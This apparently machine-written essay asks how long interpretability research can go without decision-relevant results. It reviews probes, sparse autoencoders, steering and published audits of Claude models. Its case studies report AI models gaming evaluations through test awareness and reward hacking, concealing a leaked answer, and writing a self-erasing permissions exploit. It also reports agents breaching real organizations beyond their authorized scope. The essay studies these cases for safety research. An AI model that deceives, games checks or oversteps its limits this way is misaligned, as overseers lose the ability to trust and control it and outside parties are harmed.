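# How long can interpretability go without decision-relevant results before its option-value defense weakens?

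## What is the option-value defense of interpretability?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behavior by examining its internal computations. Researchers in its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer a model into understandable components and work out how they interact. The field began in the mid-2010s with networks that classify images and turned to language models around 2021. It now has teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at various nonprofits, startups and universities.

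Many of the people who fund and practice interpretability hope it will make powerful AI safer. Critics object that it has rarely or never changed what a company did with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The option-value defense against this objection is that interpretability is worth funding now because people may need it later, even if it changes no decision today. The term comes from economics, where an option is a right to act later. Buying one can be sensible even if the holder never uses it. But options have a price and usually an expiry date, which raises the question of how many years interpretability can go without results before the defense weakens.

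### The tools

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers of arithmetic into a probability for each possible next word. The intermediate numbers are its activations. Anyone who has the model can read all of them, but they are unlabeled because a training process set the model's parameters, rather than an engineer writing the steps.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. They run the model on labeled examples, record the activations $h$ at some layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Running a fitted probe takes almost no compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had become "a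 big convert to probes", which he considers boring and effective.

Steering changes a model's behavior by replacing its activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, which adds or subtracts a direction $v$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $v$ might be the average difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

Single neurons rarely match single concepts, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo it by rewriting the activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Its training penalizes both the error in the reconstruction $\hat h$ and the total strength of the active features $f$, typically by minimizing $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$. Some features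 are easy to interpret. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions one for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. He reports over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the SAE had found at most about 3% of them.

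A circuit is a group of features that work together over several steps. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, where researchers start from a model's parts and try to work out what each one does, from concept-based methods, where they start from a concept and look for it inside the model. Probes are concept-based, so they can only find what somebody thought to look for.

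### Why behavioral tests might fail

Behavioral methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. They are familiar, need few resources, and work for ordinary faults. They are less reliable for detecting a deceptive model, one that behaves well under testing in order to pursue aims its developers would reject. A safe model and a competent deceptive one would both produce clean test results, so a clean result does little to tell them apart. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist: you may learn something from the answer, but nobody would rely on it.

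He also says that training might produce models that merely appear aligned, because developers reward models for looking good on whatever the developers can observe. He therefore proposes treating interpretability like a test set, which is data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that it gives an unbiased measure of performance. That means developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability readings, because doing so would destroy the readings' independence. They should also avoid consulting the readings too often to adjust a single training run, since each consultation leaks a little information into training.

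Part of this worry is no longer hypothetical. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations, which is called evaluation awareness. When Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internal state so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, its behavior got worse. Behavioral scores can therefore overstate safety. This is far from showing that a model is deceptive, since a model can behave better under observation without any hidden long-term aim, but it means we can't assume that models behave the same way in tests and in real use.

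Amodei argues for interpretability on the grounds that someone who understands a mechanism can work out what it would do in circumstances nobody can create. Opening a watch, for example, can reveal a worn part that is about to fail while the watch still ticks normally.

### Three defenses that people run together

The insurance defense follows from this argument. It holds that behavioral methods will at some point fail against a deceptive system, and that developers will then need a mature way of looking inside, which they cannot build quickly. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) hold a strong version of it, writing in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". The defense predicts very little about the present. While behavioral tests still catch the problems that models have, internal methods will look redundant, and we should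 expect few results from them. But the defense does imply that behavioral tests will become less trustworthy as models improve, and that the internal tools are getting better.

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he gives up that belief in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He says the usual argument holds behavioral methods to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. SAEs reconstruct activations with error and miss features, and researchers have no ground truth for checking explanations. There may be a long tail of messy special-case rules behind the clean structure, and a capable model might learn to organize its computations so that the tools misread them. He is especially doubtful about proving a negative, because a researcher who finds no deception circuit may have overlooked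 it. He thinks finding positive signs of misalignment is more feasible.

He replaces it with a portfolio defense, in which interpretability is one imperfect layer among several. Its value depends on whether it fails on the same models as the other layers. Suppose, hypothetically, that behavioral tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an interpretability probe misses 60%. If the misses are independent, 12% of deceptive models get past both. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing, and 20% still get past both.

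An interpretability layer can also be useful because it takes little compute. A probe can monitor every conversation and trigger a slower check, such as a second model reading the first one's reasoning, only when it flags something. Interpretability can also repair another layer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a steering direction for evaluation awareness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasizes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

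Unlike the insurance defense, the portfolio defense leads to a strong prediction that internal methods should already provide added signal (information beyond what behavioral methods reveal with similar resources) on today's models. If they don't, they aren't working as a layer of the portfolio.

A third defense is that interpretability is basic science, whose payoffs nobody can foresee. Bau (2025) makes this case in *In Defense of Curiosity* through the story of Galileo's telescope. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. On this defense, we can expect understanding to accumulate, but we can't tell in advance where it will be useful. In one case, the benefit went to people building models rather than people checking them. Orgad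 and colleagues credit research on induction heads, small circuits that let a model continue a repeated pattern, with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the standard language-model architecture.

The defenses are compatible, and Amodei uses two of them in close succession, asking for safety "in several different, independent ways" and then pointing to situations that nobody can test directly. But switching between them under pressure is a problem. If interpretability compares poorly with behavioral methods, the portfolio defense is weakened. A defender who then falls back on the insurance defense protects the funding but abandons the claim that the comparison tested.

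### The case against, and a reply

By 2023, critics within the AI safety community were arguing that for anything a safety researcher wants to do with interpretability, another method would probably work better. They thought this was especially true of detecting deception. If a lab announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, they expected that the lab would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

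They had several reasons. Interpretability tended to explain phenomena that other methods had already discovered. For example, researchers noticed the sudden jump in pattern-copying during training by measuring behavior, then explained it with induction heads. It is also hard to tell from individual features whether a model is dangerous, since a feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that plans violence or to one that recognizes weapons in photographs. And a deceptive model may contain no deceptive thoughts to find. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, but might still do so if the opportunity came. This last point weakens the insurance defense most, because a scan for scheming would find nothing in such a model and so would be little evidence that it is safe.

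The critics also worried that interpretability was drawing researchers away from other safety work. By their count, 14 of the 16 projects at a June 2023 training program for new safety researchers were on interpretability. They favored reading models' written reasoning, adversarial testing, and work on regulation.

The published reply argues that this case is too sweeping. If the claim is that interpretability fails to help in nearly all plausible futures, a defender needs only one concrete future, with non-negligible probability, in which it does help. The reply then sketches some. Undetectable deception is possible in principle, since a program's behavior can be hidden cryptographically, but training produces programs of a special, learnable kind that probably don't resemble ciphers. Researchers also don't need to understand every neuron. Engineers judge a bridge without tracking its crystal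 structure, and if deception is similarly a large-scale pattern, checking for it at each word might take little compute. The reply is most sympathetic to the objection that the tools will arrive too late, and least confident in answering it. It points out that techniques are multiplying but concedes that the field may still be on the wrong track.

The reply does not present any of these scenarios as more likely than not, and it concedes that they do not make interpretability more important than other safety work. It does justify "some amount" of fundamental research, because an option that might prove useful has some value. But the critics had already agreed that the number of interpretability researchers should be above zero. The remaining dispute is over how much to spend, which plausible scenarios cannot settle without probabilities.

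### Which observation would the insurance defense forbid?

Critics call the option-value defense unfalsifiable because its defenders can explain any outcome in a way that could be true, so no outcome counts against it. If interpretability contributes nothing to any model release for another five years, defenders can say that no deceptive system had yet appeared. If behavioral tests catch every serious flaw in that time, they can say the flaws were easy to catch. If a scan finds no deception, they can say that either the model is honest or the tools are immature. If a deceptive model passes the scan and causes harm, they can say the field needed more money.

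Amodei's own essay contains a version of the problem. He writes that nobody has solid real-world evidence of deception or power-seeking because nobody can "catch the models red-handed" having such thoughts, and he expects interpretability to be the most likely source of that evidence. He may be right, but on this account both the presence and the absence of evidence for the danger are reasons to develop interpretability.

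Bayes' rule makes the charge exact. Let $U$ be the claim that the research program will work when developers need it, and let $S$ be a period of silence, with no decision-relevant results. Then

$$\frac{P(U\mid S)}{P(\text{not }U\mid S)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(S\mid U)}{P(S\mid \text{not }U)}.$$

A defender who says that a lack of decision-relevant results proves nothing is saying that the last fraction equals 1, meaning that such a lack is equally likely whether or not the program works. But then results are also equally likely either way, so a success cannot count in the program's favor. Anyone who cites a successful audit as support has therefore accepted that years without one count at least slightly against the program.

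The insurance defense is easier to test when its two claims are separated, and neither test has to wait for a real deceptive system. A year without fires does not refute a fire policy, but a buyer can still ask how likely a fire is and whether the insurer could pay. The first claim is that deceptive systems will defeat behavioral methods. It would be contradicted if behavioral methods kept exposing models that have both the skill and the motive to hide. The second claim is that internal methods will succeed where behavioral ones fail. It would be contradicted if internal methods repeatedly failed on models in which researchers had planted a flaw that behavioral tests cannot find.

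The one remaining defense is that the tools will improve. Only a deadline can rule that out, and Amodei gave one, 2027, for reliably detecting most model problems. The choice of measure matters too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, scoring them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but six months into the field's SAE work the team had learned little "either way" about whether SAEs would deliver what it wanted. It learned more by testing the falsifiable prediction that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

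### What counts as a result

Here, a decision-relevant result is a finding that changes, or could have changed, a choice about training, releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model. "Changed a decision" can mean anything from a paragraph in a report to a canceled launch, so a five-level scale helps to classify individual cases.

| Rung | What the finding did | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
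| 1 | Appeared in a report | A release document describes the analysis, and every choice would have been the same without it |
| 2 | Changed a test | Evaluators add, redesign or rerun a test because of what they saw inside the model |
| 3 | Changed confidence in a conclusion | Evaluators become more or less sure that the model is safe |
| 4 | Changed training or safeguards | The developer removes training data, retrains the model or installs a monitor |
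| 5 | Changed a release decision | The developer delays, restricts or withdraws the model, or releases one it would have held back |

Rungs 4 and 5 qualify as decision-relevant, and rung 1 alone never does. Whether rungs 2 and 3 qualify depends on what "could have changed" means. Suppose a developer values releasing a safe model at 1, releasing a deceptive one at −100, and holding a model back at 0. If $p$ is the probability that the model is deceptive, the expected value of release is $1-101p$, so the developer should release the model when $p$ is below about 1%. A scan that can only move $p$ between 0.2% and 0.8% can change the developer's confidence but not the decision, but a scan that could have pushed $p$ to 3% was decision-relevant even if it came back clean. To show that a clean scan was decision-relevant, the developer needs to have written down beforehand which reading would have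 stopped the release, because otherwise they could claim that almost any analysis mattered.

Two complications affect how to read the ladder. First, Amodei's test-set rules discourage developers from feeding internal readings back into training, so a company that followed them would produce fewer results on rung 4 by design, though the rules don't restrict rung 5. Second, in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a researcher who works on controlling untrusted models doubted that evidence from internals alone would convince other people that a model was deceptive. If so, a correct finding could stall on rung 3 because the executives who control the release don't believe it.

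Orgad and colleagues offer the nearest published standard. They call interpretability work actionable if it yields insights that guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, and they define actions as human decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". They grade work on concreteness (how precisely it specifies the action) and validation (how much evidence shows that the action helps).

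Their counterfactual test is the same as the ladder's, but they apply it to a much wider range of actions. These include a radiologist deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, an engineer routing hard questions to a stronger model, and chess grandmasters learning new concepts from AlphaZero. They also give credit for what a finding enables, whereas the ladder records what a developer did or was prepared to do. Techniques for editing facts stored in a model score high on both of their scales but don't reach the ladder's first rung until someone uses them in assessing or building a frontier model.

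Their standard is also stricter than common practice in that researchers would have to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning rather than with one another. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering. The same comparison is needed on every rung, because if a quick behavioral test would have led the developer to the same choice, using interpretability didn't change the decision.

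## Has interpretability already informed a decision about a frontier model?

Interpretability has informed decisions about training and safeguards. At least one developer has fixed training problems it found with an interpretability tool, and companies now use activation probes in safeguards. These cases reach rung 4 of the ladder. No published case reaches rung 5, where interpretability changes a release decision. Critics are therefore right that results are missing for release decisions, but they exaggerate how much is missing elsewhere.

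Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, documents in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's Claude models come in several lines, with Sonnet in the middle, Opus above it and Mythos at the top. An obvious weakness of the cards is that the company writes them. A finding could have delayed a launch without outsiders hearing about it, and a team can describe an analysis at length even if no executive used it.

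| Case | Rung | What would probably have happened without the internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 3 | The same release. Testers would have known that the model recognized tests, but not how much this improved its scores |
| Monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview's training (April 2026) | 4 | People and models reading transcripts would have caught some of the same problems. Nobody has published how many |
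| Analysis of Mythos Preview's cover-ups (April 2026) | 3 | The same incidents would have come to light, with the model's intent less clear |
| Steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 3 | The same release |
| Probes in deployed safeguards | 4 | A classifier that reads text could do a similar job with more compute |

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Behavioral tests exposed the problem first. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 objected that it seemed to be in a test, or refused on those grounds, in about 13% of conversations produced by an automated auditor (a second model that invents risky scenarios and plays them out). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version and found unprompted remarks about evaluation in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that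 tests models for deception, warned that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates might be partly due to its awareness of being tested.

Anyone reading the transcripts could therefore tell that the scores were suspect, but not how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognized the tests, or how often it recognized one without mentioning it.

Anthropic's interpretability team trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare the final model with a snapshot from early in the later stage of training. They ran both on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The ten features whose activation grew most included several for fake or fictional content. For one set of scenarios, the team measured activations only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks about a test could not have caused those activations.

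The team also found signs of silent awareness without using activations. Before choosing each word, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Logit diff amplification takes the logits $\ell$ from a new and an old version of a model and exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}}).$$

At $\alpha=1$, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 called out tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary model had not. Logits are outputs, so a purely behavioral method could have given testers reason to suspect that the model was recognizing tests without saying so.

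The team needed steering to estimate how the awareness affected the model's behavior. They assembled 14 directions that might represent the awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between the model's activations on paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They then subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations throughout the text and reran the tests.

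On 100 prompts that offered a chance to misbehave, the unmodified model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention testing less often. Most directions led to misbehavior on 1–5% of prompts or none, and the highest rates were 8–9%. In one scenario, the model played a company's assistant and learned that a compliance scan might uncover its own misconduct. The unmodified model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test, but it deleted the files when one direction was subtracted.

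Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might damage it and make it behave badly. To check for this, the team subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. This reduced talk of testing less than subtracting the other features did, and it produced no misaligned actions. The control is better suited to the SAE directions than to the prompt-pair directions, whose strengths the team did not standardize. This limitation matters because *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts.

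The figure of roughly 8% is also imprecise. Eight misaligned actions in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of these prompts without steering, which is within that range. So we can't tell from this experiment alone whether Sonnet 4.5 with its awareness suppressed behaves better than Sonnet 4.

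Results on other tests were more reassuring. On 50 prompts that invited the model to sabotage research, steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to at most a few, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. In financial crime scenarios, steering produced no misbehavior. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering, and in some cases became worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that growing awareness of tests explained some of the improvement during training, and that the model had also become better behaved for other reasons.

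Subtracting a direction might also remove a disposition to behave ethically, if the direction mixed that disposition with awareness of tests. The subtraction would then cause misbehavior even in a model that behaved the same whether or not it was being tested. Anthropic considered this unlikely, since neither the paired prompts nor the features seemed to involve good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out. It also looked for a relationship between awareness and misbehavior without steering, in 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the awareness features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance.

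Sources disagree about how much to claim for this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the ability to evaluate a frontier model for alignment "broke" and that interpretability researchers fixed it. It describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic makes the milder claim that the results can be explained without sophisticated deception, because noticing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* agrees that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model. Anthropic's reading fits the data better, since suppressing the model's awareness of being tested left it at least comparable to its predecessors in alignment.

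Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections against misuse and theft that it applies to models with certain dangerous capabilities. It based that choice on capability tests, particularly in biology. If steering had raised the rate of misbehavior to 60%, the clean scores would have been almost worthless, and Anthropic might have held the model back. But the published account of the decision includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities and none for misbehavior under steering, so the audit stays on rung 3.

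Anthropic relied on behavioral evidence alone when it left out the full results of a test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The suite involved blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the model's responses mentioned being tested so often that Anthropic no longer trusted the suite. Anthropic assumed that the model was also aware of being tested when its responses didn't mention it. For Sonnet 4.5, internal evidence added an estimate of how much this awareness mattered, and some reassurance that it mattered "not very much".

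### Fixing the training of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a stronger case. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes using a monitor to read its activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

The team began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task as intended), and found SAE features that matched them. It regularly sampled transcripts from training, recorded each feature's peak activation, and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts and threw out cases such as the model merely writing fiction about a manipulative character. Staff then read the most worrying groups.

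Anthropic says that it "sometimes mitigated training issues" that this monitor surfaced. It never used the activations as a reward or penalty, which is consistent with Amodei's test-set rules. These fixes are the clearest published example of internal evidence changing how a company trained a frontier model, although Anthropic describes them only in general terms.

It is less clear that Anthropic needed internal evidence to make these decisions. In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be graded. In another, it couldn't complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened an application finder and used it to run commands. Someone reading the transcripts could have noticed either episode. A third episode is stronger evidence of interpretability's value. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied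 them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing activated while the model planned it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones.

Anthropic had other ways to find bad training tasks. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on Mythos Preview, describes a check of the training environments before training began. The check found numerous faults, including opportunities for reward hacking, but missed others. Anthropic also monitored episodes during training. A count of the problems that the activation monitor caught and these other checks missed would show how much the monitor added, but Anthropic has not published one.

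The team also tried to find out why training had made Mythos Preview more likely to cheat on tasks and overstep its instructions. It struggled to trace the changes to particular internal representations, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different points in training. Searching the training data was simpler and worked better. In some cases, a search for key phrases and commands from the bad behavior turned up examples that had directly reinforced it.

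Steering sometimes had unexpected effects, which matters for using features as controls. Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked, apparently because it deliberated less. When the model was hunting for login credentials in one session, strongly adding a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. A monitor could therefore use the feature to detect that the model has registered a risk, but not to tell whether it is about to go ahead.

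### Telling an accident from a cover-up

Internal evidence is most useful when a model's text supports more than one interpretation. In one internal session, Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the breadth was unintentional. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The model then widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

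A monitor reading the model's reasoning would have caught the cover-up too, since the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The activations mainly added evidence that the original search was accidental.

In another session, the model used a configuration file to gain permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and wrote the exploit so that it would erase itself. A comment in the code gave a plausible innocent reason for the erasure, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation were active in the model. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a model it had trained to turn activations into short descriptions in ordinary language, and one of the descriptions was "cleanup to avoid detection". *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online post, reproduces a passage of the card saying that analysis of episodes like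 these indicated awareness of deception even where the model's output and reasoning were ambiguous. Interpretability therefore added evidence on a question that matters to the insurance defense.

The evidence is still hard to check. A verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic relies on themes that recur over many words. In one case, the model deleted a test file despite being told not to modify any, and it never wrote about how its work would be graded. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the words. Anthropic found no grading feature with the SAE, which it attributes to the SAE's limitations. That may be correct, but a researcher who accepts a positive result from either tool, even when the other finds nothing, will overcount hidden thoughts. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden thoughts about grading changed what the model did.

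The team also used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognized tests. The verbalizer classified 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits as showing awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% as ambiguous. In ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, it classified seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, as showing awareness. Developers can use a comparison like this to find which tests the model recognizes as artificial, which they can't learn from transcripts alone if the awareness is unspoken. But a separate probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

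Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with a better control. It built the control directions from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, so that they resembled the test-awareness directions, which were built the same way. Steering the model away from test awareness made it moderately more willing to help people with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

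### Findings that did not stop a release

None of this visibly affected whether Anthropic released the model. The company restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, but Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported that its stated reason was the model's skill at finding unknown security flaws, which anyone can measure without examining the model's internals.

Interpretability has a small role in the *Alignment Risk Update*, where Anthropic rates the risk of Mythos Preview acting harmfully on its own initiative as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Part of the argument deals with a model so cautious that it hides its aims for many months after release, which is the case the insurance defense is meant to cover. Anthropic mainly answers that its models up to Opus 4.6 were too poor at concealment to do this without an earlier slip. It then says that it is "further reassured"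 by the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models. The rating would probably have been the same without that sentence.

But the main answer gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic says it gives less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large. This partly supports the insurance defense, which predicts that outside evidence will weaken in this way.

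The same pattern holds for other releases, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) described interpretability methods as "practical tools" for investigating the model's behavior. The company found increases in some kinds of misbehavior, including a better ability to conceal sabotage, but none affected its decision to deploy. Its hardest judgment was whether the model could do AI research autonomously. Opus 4.6 scored at about the level where benchmarks could no longer easily rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought the release was correct but the process behind it was breaking down.

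Opus 4.7 is the closest to a counterexample, because Anthropic released it even though evidence from its internals pointed toward caution. According to a summary by the technology site AllThings.How, suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested increased deceptive behavior more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and had not fully resolved it when it released the model.

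That choice is defensible because steering is an artificial intervention, and a larger effect could come from a cleaner direction or a stronger push as well as from a less honest model. But anyone who argues this concedes that the method isn't yet reliable enough to stop a launch. The alternative is that the finding was reliable and Anthropic had no rule requiring anyone to act on it. Better interpretability would help only with the first problem.

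Later cards continued in the same way. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models had, but Anthropic left its overall risk rating unchanged. A critic argued in *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* that the company was underestimating the model's awareness of being tested, and that monitors which read written reasoning will miss whatever the model doesn't write down. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still released Fable 5, the closely related general-access model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in that model.

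There is less public evidence for other companies. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI estimated how often the model deceived users by using a monitor that read its reasoning. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 tested for stealth and situational awareness, two abilities a model would need in order to deceive its developers. Both companies used behavioral methods. They may well also use evidence from inside their models privately, but the public case for interpretability in pre-release testing depends heavily on one company, whose chief executive is among the field's strongest advocates.

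### Do probes in safeguards count?

Companies have gone furthest with probes, the simplest interpretability tool. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers say their work informed the deployment of probes that detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard that screens conversations with a probe on the model's activations and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Installing a monitor is a rung 4 decision. Without probes, the companies could have had a separate model read the text of every conversation, as earlier safeguards did, but that would have used more compute.

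Whether interpretability deserves credit for this is disputed. A probe detects a property without explaining how the model computes it or what the model does with it. Training a linear classifier is also a standard machine-learning technique, so critics can reasonably say that probes would exist even if nobody had ever tried to reverse-engineer a neural network. If interpretability is defined strictly as research that explains behavior, a misuse probe does not qualify.

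Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely accepts the point about labels. It answers "no" when asked whether its approach is really mechanistic interpretability, and adds that the question doesn't matter much. It says the same about the Sonnet 4.5 audit, whose main result was an application rather than an advance in understanding. But it defends the expertise, because people who had spent years working with model internals were best placed to do that audit.

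The answer depends on which work is being funded. The probe and steering results are good evidence for employing people who can work with activations, but poor evidence for funding reverse engineering, which produced few of the results above. Anthropic classes the activation verbalizer as a non-mechanistic technique, and the best steering direction for Sonnet 4.5 came from two short prompts. The main exception is the monitoring of Mythos Preview's training, which relied on SAE features.

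Deployed probes also provide little evidence about the insurance defense. They are used to detect users' requests for help with something dangerous, and those requests appear in the text. A deceptive model would be hiding its own aims, and there might be no confirmed examples of this to train a probe on.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face, which had no access to the internals of OpenAI's models, was the first to report the attack, on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

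In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. As the title indicates, METR based this judgment on what the agents did, wrote and sent to one another. OpenAI may also have examined the agents' activations, but neither the discovery of the attack nor METR's explanation of the agents' motive depended on that.

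An activation monitor might have warned OpenAI in time, though this is speculation, and a monitor on the agents' messages might have done the same. A few months before, Anthropic's activation monitor had flagged Mythos Preview for searching a file system for grading criteria, a mild version of the same behavior.

Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own on July 30. Anadolu Agency's article that month, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied both of the named models and found that Mythos 5 was aware of crossing lines when it acted recklessly. The finding correctly described a tendency but did not prevent the harm, though the misconfiguration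 was a human error that reading activations would not have fixed.

In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents of misbehavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Months of interpretability findings had not changed the rating.

In the year's clearest rung 5 decision, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). Interpretability could have contributed to those tests, but the reported reason was the model's behavior. With Opus 4.7, the worrying result appeared only when researchers altered the model's activations, and the company went ahead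 with the release. Two cases at different companies don't establish a rule, but they fit the doubt that evidence from internals alone would persuade the people who control a release.

These incidents only partly test the insurance defense, because both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models misbehaved during tests. A defender can fairly say that the insured event has not happened yet. The incidents weigh more against the portfolio defense, which holds that internal methods provide useful warnings now. Still, Anthropic's earliest breach dated from April and the public heard about it at the end of July, so there was plenty of room for another layer to improve on behavioral monitoring.

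## Can the insurance claim be tested before a deceptive system exists?

Researchers can't test the insurance claim directly today, because it is about how tools will perform on deceptive systems that don't yet exist or haven't been caught. But they can build substitutes, such as model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They can also run auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

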